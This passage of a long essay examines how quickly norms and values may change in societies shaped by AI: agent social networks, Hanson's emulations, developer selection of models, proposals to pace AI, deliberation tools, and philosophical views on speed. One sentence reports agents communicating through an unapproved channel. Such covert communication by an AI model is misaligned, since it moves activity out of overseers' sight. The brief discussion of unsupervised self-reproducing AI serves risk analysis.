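Irregular timing is indirect evidence of human direction. An agent that posts exactly every four hours and then misses two days because its owner's computer is off can score about 1.5 for irregularity. Promotional language, another possible sign, was no more common among the irregular agents. Li's best evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular agents made up 88% of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, as one would expect if their owners were watching closely. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the dramatic posts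 are poor evidence of what agents do by themselves.

This makes other studies of the site harder to interpret. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that no people take part in the interactions. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds many of the statistical patterns of human online communities among about 185,000 active agents, but human owners could have produced some of these patterns. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. Agents posted more after they received many upvotes, and their later posts moved away from the personality their owners had given them. They also adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. If the agents did this themselves, approval from other agents can change an agent's behaviour within weeks, without retraining.

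But the conversations were mostly shallow. Li found that 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and agents rarely returned each other's attention. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the site is only a thin imitation of human behaviour online. Norms would need longer exchanges than these to spread through argument.

Agents do not always need a site built by people to communicate with each other. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through a channel nobody had approved.

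### Hanson's fast copies of human minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines a population of copied human minds. He assumes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them on computers before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. Employers copy the most productive of these emulations, or "ems", in huge numbers, so most ems descend from a small number of people. He expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, and the era might last only a year or two in human time.

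At that speed, an em experiences a thousand years in one calendar year. Copying would keep ems' values close to those of the few people scanned, but each copy would then learn from its own life. Hanson also expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so employers would retire old ems and train fresh copies of younger versions. If an em lost its flexibility after a century of experience, a new generation could take over about every five weeks.

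Ems (brain emulations) complicate the argument about speed because their thinking would accelerate along with their technology. An em could deliberate about a norm for twenty subjective years in just over a week of calendar time, and in a society of ems the norm's effects on other ems would appear equally fast. Since nearly everything would speed up by the same amount for them, ems could argue, experiment and correct mistakes much as people do now.

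People living beside ems would have no such advantage. If ems set a norm for how people raise children, its results would still take twenty calendar years to appear, which is 20,000 years of an em's experience. By then the ems might no longer hold the values that led them to choose the norm.

AI agents that run fast and keep memories could have a similar advantage over people in judging norms that affect only agents, even though today's AI systems are not scanned brains and gain experience differently.

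### Culture without human participants

Kulveit's claim that human hosts limit how harmful a belief can become is part of a wider argument. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well mainly because they need people to take part. Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spreads, but people still had to write, choose and pass on the content. AI could take over each of these roles.

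Kulveit and colleagues treat faster cultural change as a danger in itself, even if people remain the audience. AI systems could try out huge numbers of stories, slogans and moral doctrines and keep those that hold people's attention. Societies have usually developed resistance to harmful ideas through experience, as they slowly did with spam and online radicalisation. That resistance comes too late if new ideas arrive faster than people can gain the experience.

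One example of a cultural pattern that AI systems help to spread is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Although nobody intended it, a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from Meta, which had no connection with Bing.

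This process still required people, who wrote about Sydney because they found it entertaining. Companies noticed the pattern and now usually adjust their public models to suppress it. But the harm was small and obvious. A change in what models treat as fair or important could pass through training data in the same way and attract much less attention.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if human culture survives. They compare this milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce more art and reach more people than before but have little influence over the states around them. People might likewise enjoy more music and stories than ever while AI systems determined most changes.

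### Developers as breeders

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that AI evolution is domesticated. People set the tests that models must pass and decide which ones to reproduce, as farmers decide which cattle to breed. Developers can therefore favour honesty or obedience, whereas natural selection favours whatever survives. On this view, the values of a population of agents will change only as fast as developers want and in the directions they choose.

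Few AI agents today can pay for their own computers or train their own successors, which is a strong objection to the idea that AI systems will soon evolve on their own. But change can be fast even when a breeder controls it. The breeder's equation comes from farming, where deliberate selection often changes animals faster than natural selection does.

Breeders also get traits they did not select for. Breeding dogs for flat faces, for example, produced dogs that struggle to breathe. The token market had a similar result, since a company that replaces expensive agents with cheap ones selects for low cost and may also get carelessness. The company could avoid this by testing accuracy too, but for honesty or respect for users, it may not know what to test or may see the effects only years later.

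Developers can keep an old model and restore it, an advantage no human society has had. If a new version turns out to have worse values, they could correct this in a day. The Xhosa could not bring back their cattle, and kibbutz parents could not give their grown children a different childhood. However, restoring the old model does not undo what the new one did in the meantime, and the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

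Boudry was responding to work on evolvable AI by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who accept that most selection now happens under human control. They distinguish such "breeder" settings from open "ecosystems", in which selection arises without anyone choosing. Both sides agree that such ecosystems would be dangerous, and *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) says that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could gravely threaten human societies. The two sides disagree about how near that danger is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone affordable measures against serious or irreversible harm.

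Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a way to measure when a system has become able to evolve. Based on the breeder's equation, regulators might check whether agents differ, whether their successors inherit the differences, and whether some agents leave more successors than others. Such a check would clearly find that a company's million identical copies can't evolve, but it might find that a marketplace where users copy and edit each other's successful prompts can.

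### Conventions and values

It is also unclear whether these experiments concern values. An agent that says M rather than Q has not changed its mind about anything important. Ashery and colleagues acknowledge that their letters are far from the norms people care about, such as those on gender and race, and leave such norms to future work. In the token market, the underlying model stayed the same, and replacing the prompt would have immediately restored the model's accuracy.

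The line between conventions and values is less sharp in practice. Footbinding was a convention in Mackie's sense, and parents could follow it while disliking it, but it still crippled their daughters. A convention among AI agents about which customers to serve first, or when to tell a person the truth, could also do harm even if no agent valued it.

Agents' values should still be harder to change than their choice of letters in the naming game. It makes no difference whether a group chooses M or Q, so agents have no reason to resist. Training gives models stronger tendencies about honesty or harm, and these may withstand pressure from other agents. Researchers could test this by repeating the game with moral choices in place of letters, then moving the agents to new partners and unfamiliar tasks. If the agents kept applying the group's norm where it no longer earned them points, the norm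 would have become more than a convention.

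## Proposals to buy time for reflection

A convention can spread among AI agents within hours, and a moral view might one day spread among people within a few years. People who want to judge such changes before they become universal will need more time or better ways to use it. Some proposals would slow AI down, some would protect a period of reflection from outside pressure, and some would use AI to speed up deliberation.

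### The calls to slow AI

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work. They wanted "the option to buy time" and did not call for an immediate pause. The signatories disagreed about how well pacing would work. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

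Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that democracies agree on limits to the pace of AI development, and that governments seek a deal with authoritarian rivals. He thought an "extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He mentioned public deliberation only briefly, as another benefit of the extra time.

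In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown because he did not know what anyone would do with the time. Studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models are advanced enough to learn from. Anyone who wants a delay for the sake of human values also has to explain how people would use the time.

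President Donald Trump rejected the idea within days, calling the warnings exaggerated and blaming "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) traces his position mainly to competition with China. That argument also applies to values, because Americans' norms might change just as fast if they slowed their own AI but used foreign systems that kept improving. In a September poll of 2,140 American adults, however, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026).

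Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would start with a wait of 14 days, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. METR had found that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei still opposed a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

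Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued the same day for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. Trump continued to favour voluntary safeguards. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

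Amodei's measures would gain little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days after every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Delaying one training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days, because other research would continue. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require a deal with China.

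Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once self-improvement takes off, and even then the waits would total only 12 weeks.

### What one or two years could achieve

Slowing AI can lengthen the adoption time of norms that spread because of AI, but it does not make their effects appear sooner. If a slowdown stretched the adoption time of the fast norm in the worked example from 6 years to 8, the norm would still reach a majority 17 years before the first evidence of its effects. The children born under it before that evidence appeared would equal 16.9 full years of national births, down from 18.9. If AI arrived two years later and the norm then spread as fast as before, people would gain no extra time to judge it.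 Lifland's estimate of up to five months is less than 2% of that norm's 25-year feedback time.

A two-year delay would give researchers enough time to study effects that appear quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues needed less than a year to find that most of AI's influence on political opinions had faded. Researchers could run a similar test on one generation of chatbots before a more persuasive one replaced it.

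Once nearly everyone has adopted a norm, it is too late to measure how people lived before, or to ask some communities to wait. To make slower effects easier to recognise, researchers could use a delay to record people's values and family lives, and schools or districts could agree to adopt new practices at different times. The main results would still take decades, but people would have something to compare them with. Legislators could also write expiry dates into new laws, so that keeping a rule would require another vote. These measures might shorten the time it takes to correct a mistake, but they would not make the evidence arrive sooner.

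A short delay is most valuable before a decision that nobody can reverse. If a government were about to give AI systems permanent control over some institution, even six months of public argument might expose a mistake in the plan, such as a law that contains no way to repeal it. Legislators can notice that kind of mistake without waiting a generation to see the law's effects.

### The cost to people who cannot wait

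Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, delaying it will mean that other families lose people to diseases that could have been cured. About 62 million people die each year. As with the slave trade, the people who recommend waiting may not be the ones harmed by it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has examined this cost from two moral standpoints. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he gave moral weight to everyone who might live in the distant future. Delay would waste an enormous number of these possible lives, but extinction would lose all of them. He concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

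In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only people who are already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, if it lets them keep the death rate of a healthy young adult. On average they gain from building it as long as

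1,400 × (1 − *p*) > 40,

where *p* is the probability that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any *p* below about 97%. But this compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Whether to wait a year depends on how much safer it would become in that year.

A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose AI would bring the same large benefit to everyone alive when it arrives, unless it causes a catastrophe. A delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by *r*, but a share *m* of the present population dies during it. Waiting increases the expected number of people who benefit if

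(1 − *m*) × (1 − *p* + *r*) > 1 − *p*.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. About 0.75% of people die in a year, so a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.6 percentage points. Over 25 years, roughly a fifth of the people now alive would die, so a delay that long would have to remove the entire risk to break even. The calculation leaves out future generations and the ordinary years of life that a catastrophe would cut short, both of which strengthen the case for waiting.

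In Bostrom's fuller models, the best course is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. On these assumptions, delaying a year or two to work on alignment could easily be worthwhile, but a delay long enough to test a norm about children probably would not be. The case for a long delay is stronger if people can have the cures in the meantime. Hospitals can still use existing models while work on the most advanced ones slows.

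### The long reflection and its critics

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a much longer period of thought, the "long reflection", in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. It would then spend as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best before taking steps that might commit it to one. Meanwhile, people could go on living ordinary lives and using new medicines. William MacAskill defends a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

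Centuries would be long enough to see the effects of almost any new norm, but only if some people lived under it during that time. A society that only debated communal child-rearing for three hundred years would know less about it than one kibbutz learned in thirty. MacAskill partly avoids this problem because he also describes a less demanding goal, a "morally exploratory" world in which different communities try out different ways of life.

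Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in a 2021 blog post. He argued that small local choices routinely add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse, such as cities' dependence on cars. Banning a few dramatic steps would therefore not be enough, and a long reflection would need a power able to prevent broad change worldwide.

Such a power could cause lock-in. Its rulers would decide when the reflection had gone on long enough, and they would have a motive to prolong it. Defenders could limit the ban to a few actions, such as settling other star systems or creating governments that nobody can remove. Enforcing this would take much less power, but ordinary value drift would continue, so the people who made the decision might have very different values from those who began the reflection.

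### Separating deliberation from competition

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, looked for a way to reflect without stopping the rest of the world. He noted that a true pause in competition would have to halt any economic development that could give someone an advantage later. In his proposal, people hand the competing over to AI systems instead:

1. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, each have an AI system that reliably serves them.
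2. The AI systems earn money, defend their owners and preserve their influence.
3. Alice and Bob meanwhile think about what they want, at a pace that suits them.
4. When they have decided, they tell their AI systems how to use the influence.

Competition is one of the pressures that spread norms, so removing it could lengthen adoption time. If a new way of raising children made some families richer, others would not have to copy it just to keep up. Christiano imagined people deliberating for ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but conceded that even this might not be realistic. A generation would be long enough for one full test of a norm about raising children.

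He also identified two ways competition could still interfere. First, people learn by talking to one another, but those conversations also give them chances to manipulate each other. Second, Alice and Bob would do best to agree on fair treatment while neither knows who will end up more powerful, but if they talk slowly while their AI systems compete at full speed, one of them may have won before they agree.

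Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophical problems of AI, questioned whether people would deliberate well without competition. He argued that present standards of reasoning came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread because societies that held them conquered others, and because other societies feared conquest or wanted to become as rich. He also argued that people express beliefs to show intelligence or loyalty, so without competitive pressure their standards might drift as fashions do. Dai guessed that failures of deliberation would destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed about 20%, and saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck with bad ways of thinking.

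The end of footbinding partly supports Dai, since Chinese reformers took up an old moral argument only after military defeats had humiliated the country. But the kibbutzim gave up communal sleeping mainly because mothers hated it, although no rival forced them to. Competition also tests only whether a norm helps a group to win. British slave traders had rivals for centuries, and fear of losing business to them was a reason to continue the trade. Christiano accepted that removing competition would be frightening, and suggested keeping its safer forms, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

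### AI mediators

The best-known experiment in speeding up deliberation is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that citizens could reach agreement through fair and rational discussion. It works as follows:

1. About five people privately write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
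2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the best ones.
4. The participants read and criticise the group's statement, and the system writes a revised one.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. In a direct comparison, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though the mediators were fellow participants without special training. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements included minority criticisms while reflecting the majority's position. The system did not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that rested on a false belief.

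Its developers later asked whether AI mediation could ease the familiar conflict in democracy between including many people and discussing issues in depth. Other tools have already reached larger groups. In 2025, about 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green area in Kentucky proposed some 4,000 ideas for its future and cast over a million votes on them in about a month. Software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped summarise the results. More than half of the ideas won at least 80% agreement, but many concerned local services, on which people disagree less than they do on moral questions.

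AI mediators could shorten correction time. Once researchers had shown that a norm did harm, a country might need months rather than decades to agree on a replacement. But the same tools could shorten adoption time by helping a majority form before anyone has seen the new norm's results. An eight-point rise in agreement does not show that the groups' views improved. AI mediators would help most if people used them to decide which trials to run and what evidence would change their minds.

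### Handing moral decisions to AI

An essay from Forethought argues that people should go further and hand major moral decisions to AI systems, provided the systems are guaranteed to be wise, reflective and virtuous. If there are moral truths, such systems might find them sooner than people would. If there are none, the systems could work out a compromise between people's values.

Nobody knows how to provide such guarantees. If philosophers can't agree on whether creating a happy person makes the world better, they have no agreed answer to check an AI system's against. One reader of the essay asked why a system aligned with present human values would endorse a very different morality. Developers who train a system to respect present values may prevent it from noticing faults in those values, but if they let it depart from them, people may be unable to tell moral insight from malfunction.

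Another reader objected that governments and companies can rewrite an AI system but not a person. Whoever controlled the trusted adviser would then control every institution that relied on it. The author replied that he supports a handover only to virtuous systems. But a system's owners could change it after the handover, even if it was virtuous at the time.

An AI adviser can also change the values that people use to judge its advice. The chatbots that Lyu and colleagues tested did this to some extent. After years with such an adviser, people might sincerely approve of the result, but by Carlsmith's argument about the ancient Greeks, their approval would not prove that the result was good. People could consult several independently trained advisers, though these might share a bias. They could also let some communities decide without AI advisers.

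AI advisers could help people interpret new evidence faster, but everyone would still have to wait for it to appear. Past moral errors could provide a partial test of the advisers, because the evidence about them is already available. For example, developers could train a model only on texts written before 1750 and ask it to reflect on the slave trade. If it merely defended the opinions of that period, people would have a reason not to trust its successors with present questions. Condemning the trade would show that the model could reach one conclusion that people now share.

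## Whether speed matters in itself

Most proposals to gain more time for deliberation assume that people in a hurry make mistakes or get hurt. If AI advisers could one day prevent both, anyone who still wanted values to change slowly would need another reason. A controlled comparison can test whether such a reason exists.

In two imaginary countries, grown children obey their parents and support them in old age. People in both countries come to believe that grown children owe their parents only what they would owe a good friend. This change takes a century in the slow country and five years in the fast one.

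### Removing the usual objections

People in the fast country might just be going along with one another, so suppose that every adult there hears both sides and changes willingly. Many slow changes involve less consent than that. Over a century, a new norm could take hold through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people with different views take their place, without any adult changing their mind. A fair comparison therefore requires adults in the slow country to change their minds too.

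Five years is also too short to learn how parents fare in old age when their children owe them so little. So suppose both countries copy the norm from a neighbour that has lived by it for two centuries and kept good records. They would then have the same evidence and run the same risk of error.

The fast change might be harder to undo. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk (2025) raises this worry about a technology that has spread through workplaces faster than the personal computer did and can become entrenched before anyone has examined it properly. But slow changes also become entrenched. After a century, nobody in the slow country remembers the old norm, while every adult in the fast country grew up with the old norm. Suppose a few districts in each country keep it, so that both countries could return to it equally easily.

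That leaves the difficulty of adjusting. A seventy-year-old woman in the fast country may have no savings because she expected to live with her son, whereas in the slow country she would have had decades to prepare. Suppose the government gives her a good pension and she finds the change no more stressful than a slow one would have been.

Some people may still feel that five years is too quick. The feeling is weak evidence, because someone who imagines a fast change is likely to imagine its usual costs too, whatever the example stipulates. There are three main views of whether any objection remains:

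- On the instrumental view, none does. Speed is bad only when it lets errors through, entrenches a practice or hurts people.
- On the constitutive view, a change is a people's own only if they had time to consider it, so some slowness is part of what makes a change legitimate.
- On the intrinsic view, continuity with the past has value of its own, and a fast change may destroy more of it.

### The instrumental view

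Burke and Popper defended gradualism mostly on instrumental grounds, since both wanted people to learn from each step. O'Hara (2016), in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, defends a conservatism of this kind, an attitude to change that needs no special values and follows from scepticism about how much people can know. On this view, people have less reason to go slowly where they know more.

On the instrumental view, the slow country may even be worse off. If the new norm is better, many grown children there spend decades obeying their parents when they could have stopped in year five. Nothing offsets this loss, because the comparison excludes every benefit of waiting.

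### The constitutive view

Hearing the defence is part of what makes a trial fair. A jury that convicts a guilty man within a minute, without discussing the evidence, reaches the right verdict but does not try him properly. Supporters of the constitutive view think a people can likewise reach the right values in the wrong way. They would object to the comparison's assumption that the fast country consented, because agreement counts for little if people had no time to think.

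An essay in The Brooklyn Rail (2017) applies this idea to democracy. Public deliberation makes democratic decisions legitimate, and it takes time. The essay cites Aristotle for the claim that fast deliberation is not deliberation at all. It distinguishes this useful slowness from the slowness of institutions that fail to deliberate, which citizens are right to resent. The House of Lords was slow in the bad sense in 1792, when it opened a second inquiry into the slave trade and then let it lapse.

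Whether five years is enough depends on how much else people have to think about. Someone who spends two hours a week on public questions has 520 hours in five years, which is plenty for one norm about parents and children. If twenty norms of similar importance change in the same period, each gets 26 hours. The constitutive view therefore sets a minimum, which is the time people need to consider a change properly, and taking another ninety-five years beyond that does not make the change more legitimate.

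### Wolin and Connolly on democratic time

The political theorist Sheldon Wolin argued in 1997 that democratic politics requires "a leisurely pace". Political action should follow deliberation, he thought, and deliberation takes time because people have to weigh legitimate considerations that conflict. In his view, the economy and culture now move to a different rhythm, in which new things keep making old ones obsolete. He compared fashion to war, since both make things disappear in order to replace them. William Connolly, another political theorist, quotes Wolin at length in *Neuropolitics* (2002) before disagreeing with him.

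Connolly shares some of Wolin's wish for a slower world but distrusts nostalgia for it. He argues that people in a slow and uniform society rarely meet anything that makes them question their place, so they take it for a fact of nature. He draws on Nietzsche, who thought that Europeans between about 800 and 1000 identified so closely with their roles that they forgot how much those roles owed to chance. When life speeds up, people see that their habits of work, worship or sexual life could be different, and some begin to experiment.

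Connolly emphasizes differences in pace. Clothing fashions change faster than school curricula or religious practice, and he suggests that this mismatch may have helped people renegotiate standards of femininity, chastity and deference in recent decades. He also thinks that attempts to slow the world down mostly fail because no state controls the economic forces behind the acceleration, and that frustrated people then blame groups they associate with restlessness, such as immigrants, gay people or Jews.

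He does not treat speed as good in itself. A fast pace encourages some people to experiment but drives others to demand fixed commands, and he fears that too fast a pace could end in fascism. He would restrain the fastest military and corporate processes and use longer sabbaticals and more education in middle age to give ordinary people regular breaks from a fast life.

Connolly presents this connection as plausible but does not measure it. Contact with another way of life, such as the Chinese reformers had, may loosen an oppressive identity even if life in general does not speed up. His argument also depends on some parts of life staying slow. If everything sped up together, the mismatches in speed that he thinks make people reflect would disappear.

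Connolly and Wolin are partly talking about different stages of a change. Connolly explains how people come to notice that a norm is open to question, while Wolin is concerned with how they settle the question afterwards. A society could need a jolt before it questions a norm and then years of patience to decide what to do about it.

Connolly's version of the constitutive view is also more demanding than Wolin's. He thinks ethical judgement works at several levels, some below conscious thought, and that habits and dispositions change more slowly than opinions. A father may accept in one evening that his daughter owes him no obedience and still feel insulted for years afterwards when she refuses him. If considering a value includes finding out whether one can live by it, 520 hours of argument might not be enough.

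### Cohen on conserving what exists

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the clearest statement of the intrinsic view. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He argues that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for how much value it has, and that they can also value it because of its special relation to them. He adds that people should accept some things as given.

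Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, puts the bias into a formula. Replacing *x* with *y* is right only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*),

where Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* has because it exists. Suppose that the shared households of the old norm are worth 10 and the bias adds 3. Separate households would then have to be worth more than 13 to justify the change.

This formula is for deciding whether to make a change, but both countries in the comparison make it. Cohen's bias also covers things that will exist in the future whatever anyone chooses. Separate households will exist in both countries, so they have the same claim to protection as shared ones. Bader says in a footnote that it is unclear what Cohen would think when a replacement is certain and only its date is undecided. Cherishing the old thing might require delaying the replacement, but respect for the new one might require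 indifference about the date.

Whether speed matters in itself depends on how we count the loss. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* distinguishes two versions. In the one-shot version, losing a valued thing is bad at the moment of loss, so the fast and slow countries suffer the same loss at different dates. In the long-term version, the loss is bad for as long as the thing would otherwise have lasted. If households change at an even rate, the average shared household survives for 50 years in the slow country and two and a half in the fast one, so the fast change removes an extra 47.5 years per household on average.

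But even the long-term version gives people a reason to change late rather than slowly. Suppose the fast country waits 47.5 years and then changes completely over the next five. Its shared households survive for 50 years on average, the same as in the slow country. Cohen's bias then gives no reason to prefer either country, although one changes twenty times as fast as the other.

The bias itself is also open to doubt. Cohen called it an "expensive taste" because people who have it give up value to keep valuable things. Philosophy, et cetera (2008) replies that people do prefer their own loved ones to better replacements, but that this may only show how attachment distorts preferences, sometimes for the better. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes Cohen's warning that he would not say how much weight his conservative truth should have against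 other truths. Without that weight, nobody can tell how much benefit a society should give up for continuity.

Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, tries to give the bias a stronger justification. People become attached to valuable things in their lives, and breaking an attachment hurts, which is a reason to keep the thing. This makes the bias easier to accept but turns it into a version of the instrumental view, since pain is one of the harms of adjustment that the comparison already holds equal.

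### Scheffler on tradition and Miller on control

Samuel Scheffler bases his conservatism on what it is to value something. *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* (Cholbi 2015) quotes him on the nearly conceptual link between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. Scheffler argues in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) that this desire to preserve what they value gives people some of their strongest reasons to care about humanity's future.

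People in both the slow and fast countries would feel this disposition before the change, but it would fade along with the old value. Once they stopped valuing obedience, they would no longer have that reason to want it back.

Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, argues that Scheffler's reasons for following traditions explain why people might do so, but need supplementing to show that it is rational to value tradition for its own sake. Even if it is, respecting tradition need not mean resisting change. Scheffler (2009), in *Immigration and the significance of culture*, calls attempts to stop cultural change misdirected and says that legitimate preservation consists in creatively extending inherited practices. A family could extend a tradition in this sense within a month, by keeping its weekly dinner but no longer demanding obedience.

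The political philosopher David Miller (2024), in *Immigration*, comes closest to defending a limit on pace. He argues that states may have good grounds, including cultural ones, to limit both how many immigrants arrive and how fast. In a passage quoted on the website Open Borders, he writes that people have an interest in controlling their public culture, including its values. A review in *La Vie des idées* of his 2016 book explains a related worry, that newcomers with different values make it harder for a people to know what its citizens will value later, and so to control its future.

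Miller's argument is really about control, which places it nearer to the constitutive view. If people in the fast country steered their own change, they kept the control that he wants to protect. Econlib's reply to such claims is that nobody has a right to their culture, and it raises the question of whether people have more in common with their grandparents or with foreigners of their own age. The question is hard to answer, which suggests that the passing of generations changes a culture about as much as immigration does. But generational change takes about fifty years, so the reply gives weaker support for accepting an equal change in five.

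### Fast and good, slow and bad

The slow spread of footbinding was a bad change, and its quick end was a good one. The instrumental view easily explains both judgements, because the slow spread did not prevent the harm and the quick end carried little risk of error.

The constitutive view has more trouble with the fast change. Village mothers who stopped binding their daughters' feet because thread no longer sold may hardly have thought about it, yet few people would call the change illegitimate. A defender could answer that people need time to adopt values for themselves, but not to stop injuring someone else, since a six-year-old girl whose foot was breaking gained nothing from her parents' deliberation.

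The slow spread also shows that a change can take many years without the people it affects ever choosing it. Each generation could copy the last almost exactly, without anyone deciding anything. Time to reflect is also not enough without the power to refuse a change. The Crow had about 25 years of warning that the buffalo would vanish, but they could not refuse what followed.

Someone who values continuity for itself has the opposite difficulty. Footbinding spread with hardly a break between generations, so its continuity should count in its favour. Cohen can reply that his bias protects only valuable things, such as the skill that went into embroidering the tiny shoes. He then avoids approving of footbinding, but he judges it almost entirely by the harm to the girls rather than by its continuity.

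### Minds that think a thousand times faster

In all these examples, people who have more years also have more time to think. To separate the two, imagine a society whose members, like Hanson's ems, think, feel and learn a thousand times faster than people do, and whose young develop that much faster too. This society also changes a norm in five calendar years.

| | Calendar time | Time for thought | Generations that could grow up, one after another, to an age of twenty experienced years |
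|---|---|---|---|
| People in the slow country | 100 years | 100 years | 5 |
| People in the fast country | 5 years | 5 years | none |
| Fast minds, norm for their own young | 5 years | 5,000 years | 250 |
| Fast minds, norm for human children | 5 years | 5,000 years | none |

The fast minds change in as few calendar years as the people in the fast country, but they have fifty times as long to think as people in the slow country. It would be odd to tell them to wait another ninety-five years before changing how they treat their parents. So the number of calendar years cannot be what is wrong with a five-year change.

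Now suppose the reverse case, in which the people of a town have ordinary minds but sleep through 95 years of a century and change a norm in the five years they are awake. A historian would record a slow change, but the townspeople would have had no more time to consider it than people in the fast country. Their only advantage would be the evidence that neighbours had collected while they slept.

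Time for thought is not enough either if the norm is for human children, as in the last row of the table. Supporters of the constitutive view care most about time for thought. On the instrumental view, the last column often matters more, because it shows how much evidence has had time to appear. The two columns diverge when fast minds make decisions about slower ones.

Anyone who thinks continuity matters in itself has to decide whether to measure it in calendar time or experienced time. In calendar time, a custom that fast minds kept for 5,000 years of their own experience would still count as short-lived. If experienced time is the measure, the objection to the fast country is that its people had too little time to live with the old norm or let go of it, which is close to the constitutive view.

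The example also raises a problem for societies in which people live with AI systems that think much faster than they do. If everyone bound by a norm must have time to consider it, the slowest thinkers limit how quickly norms can change, and an AI system that finished deliberating in an afternoon would have to wait years for the humans. On the instrumental view, it would have to wait only as long as their thinking, or the evidence, might still reveal a mistake.

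Such minds do not exist, so intuitions about them are uncertain. The example also assumes that their feelings and habits speed up as much as their reasoning. If their reasoning alone sped up, they could finish an argument in seconds but still take years to become comfortable with its conclusion, like the father whose daughter refuses to obey him.

### What the instrumental view leaves unexplained

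The instrumental view explains most of these judgements, including why the end of footbinding was safe, why its spread was harmful, and why fast minds could safely change norms that affect only themselves. It works less well for correct changes that nobody has thought about. Suppose a broadcast could give everyone better values overnight, without errors or side effects, and could be reversed the next day. Many people would still object that someone else had changed their minds for them.

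The constitutive view explains this objection, which is to bypassing people's judgement rather than to speed. If the broadcast worked gradually over a century, it would bypass their judgement just as completely. Speed matters here because people have no chance to use their judgement during an overnight change, but may have one during a slower change.

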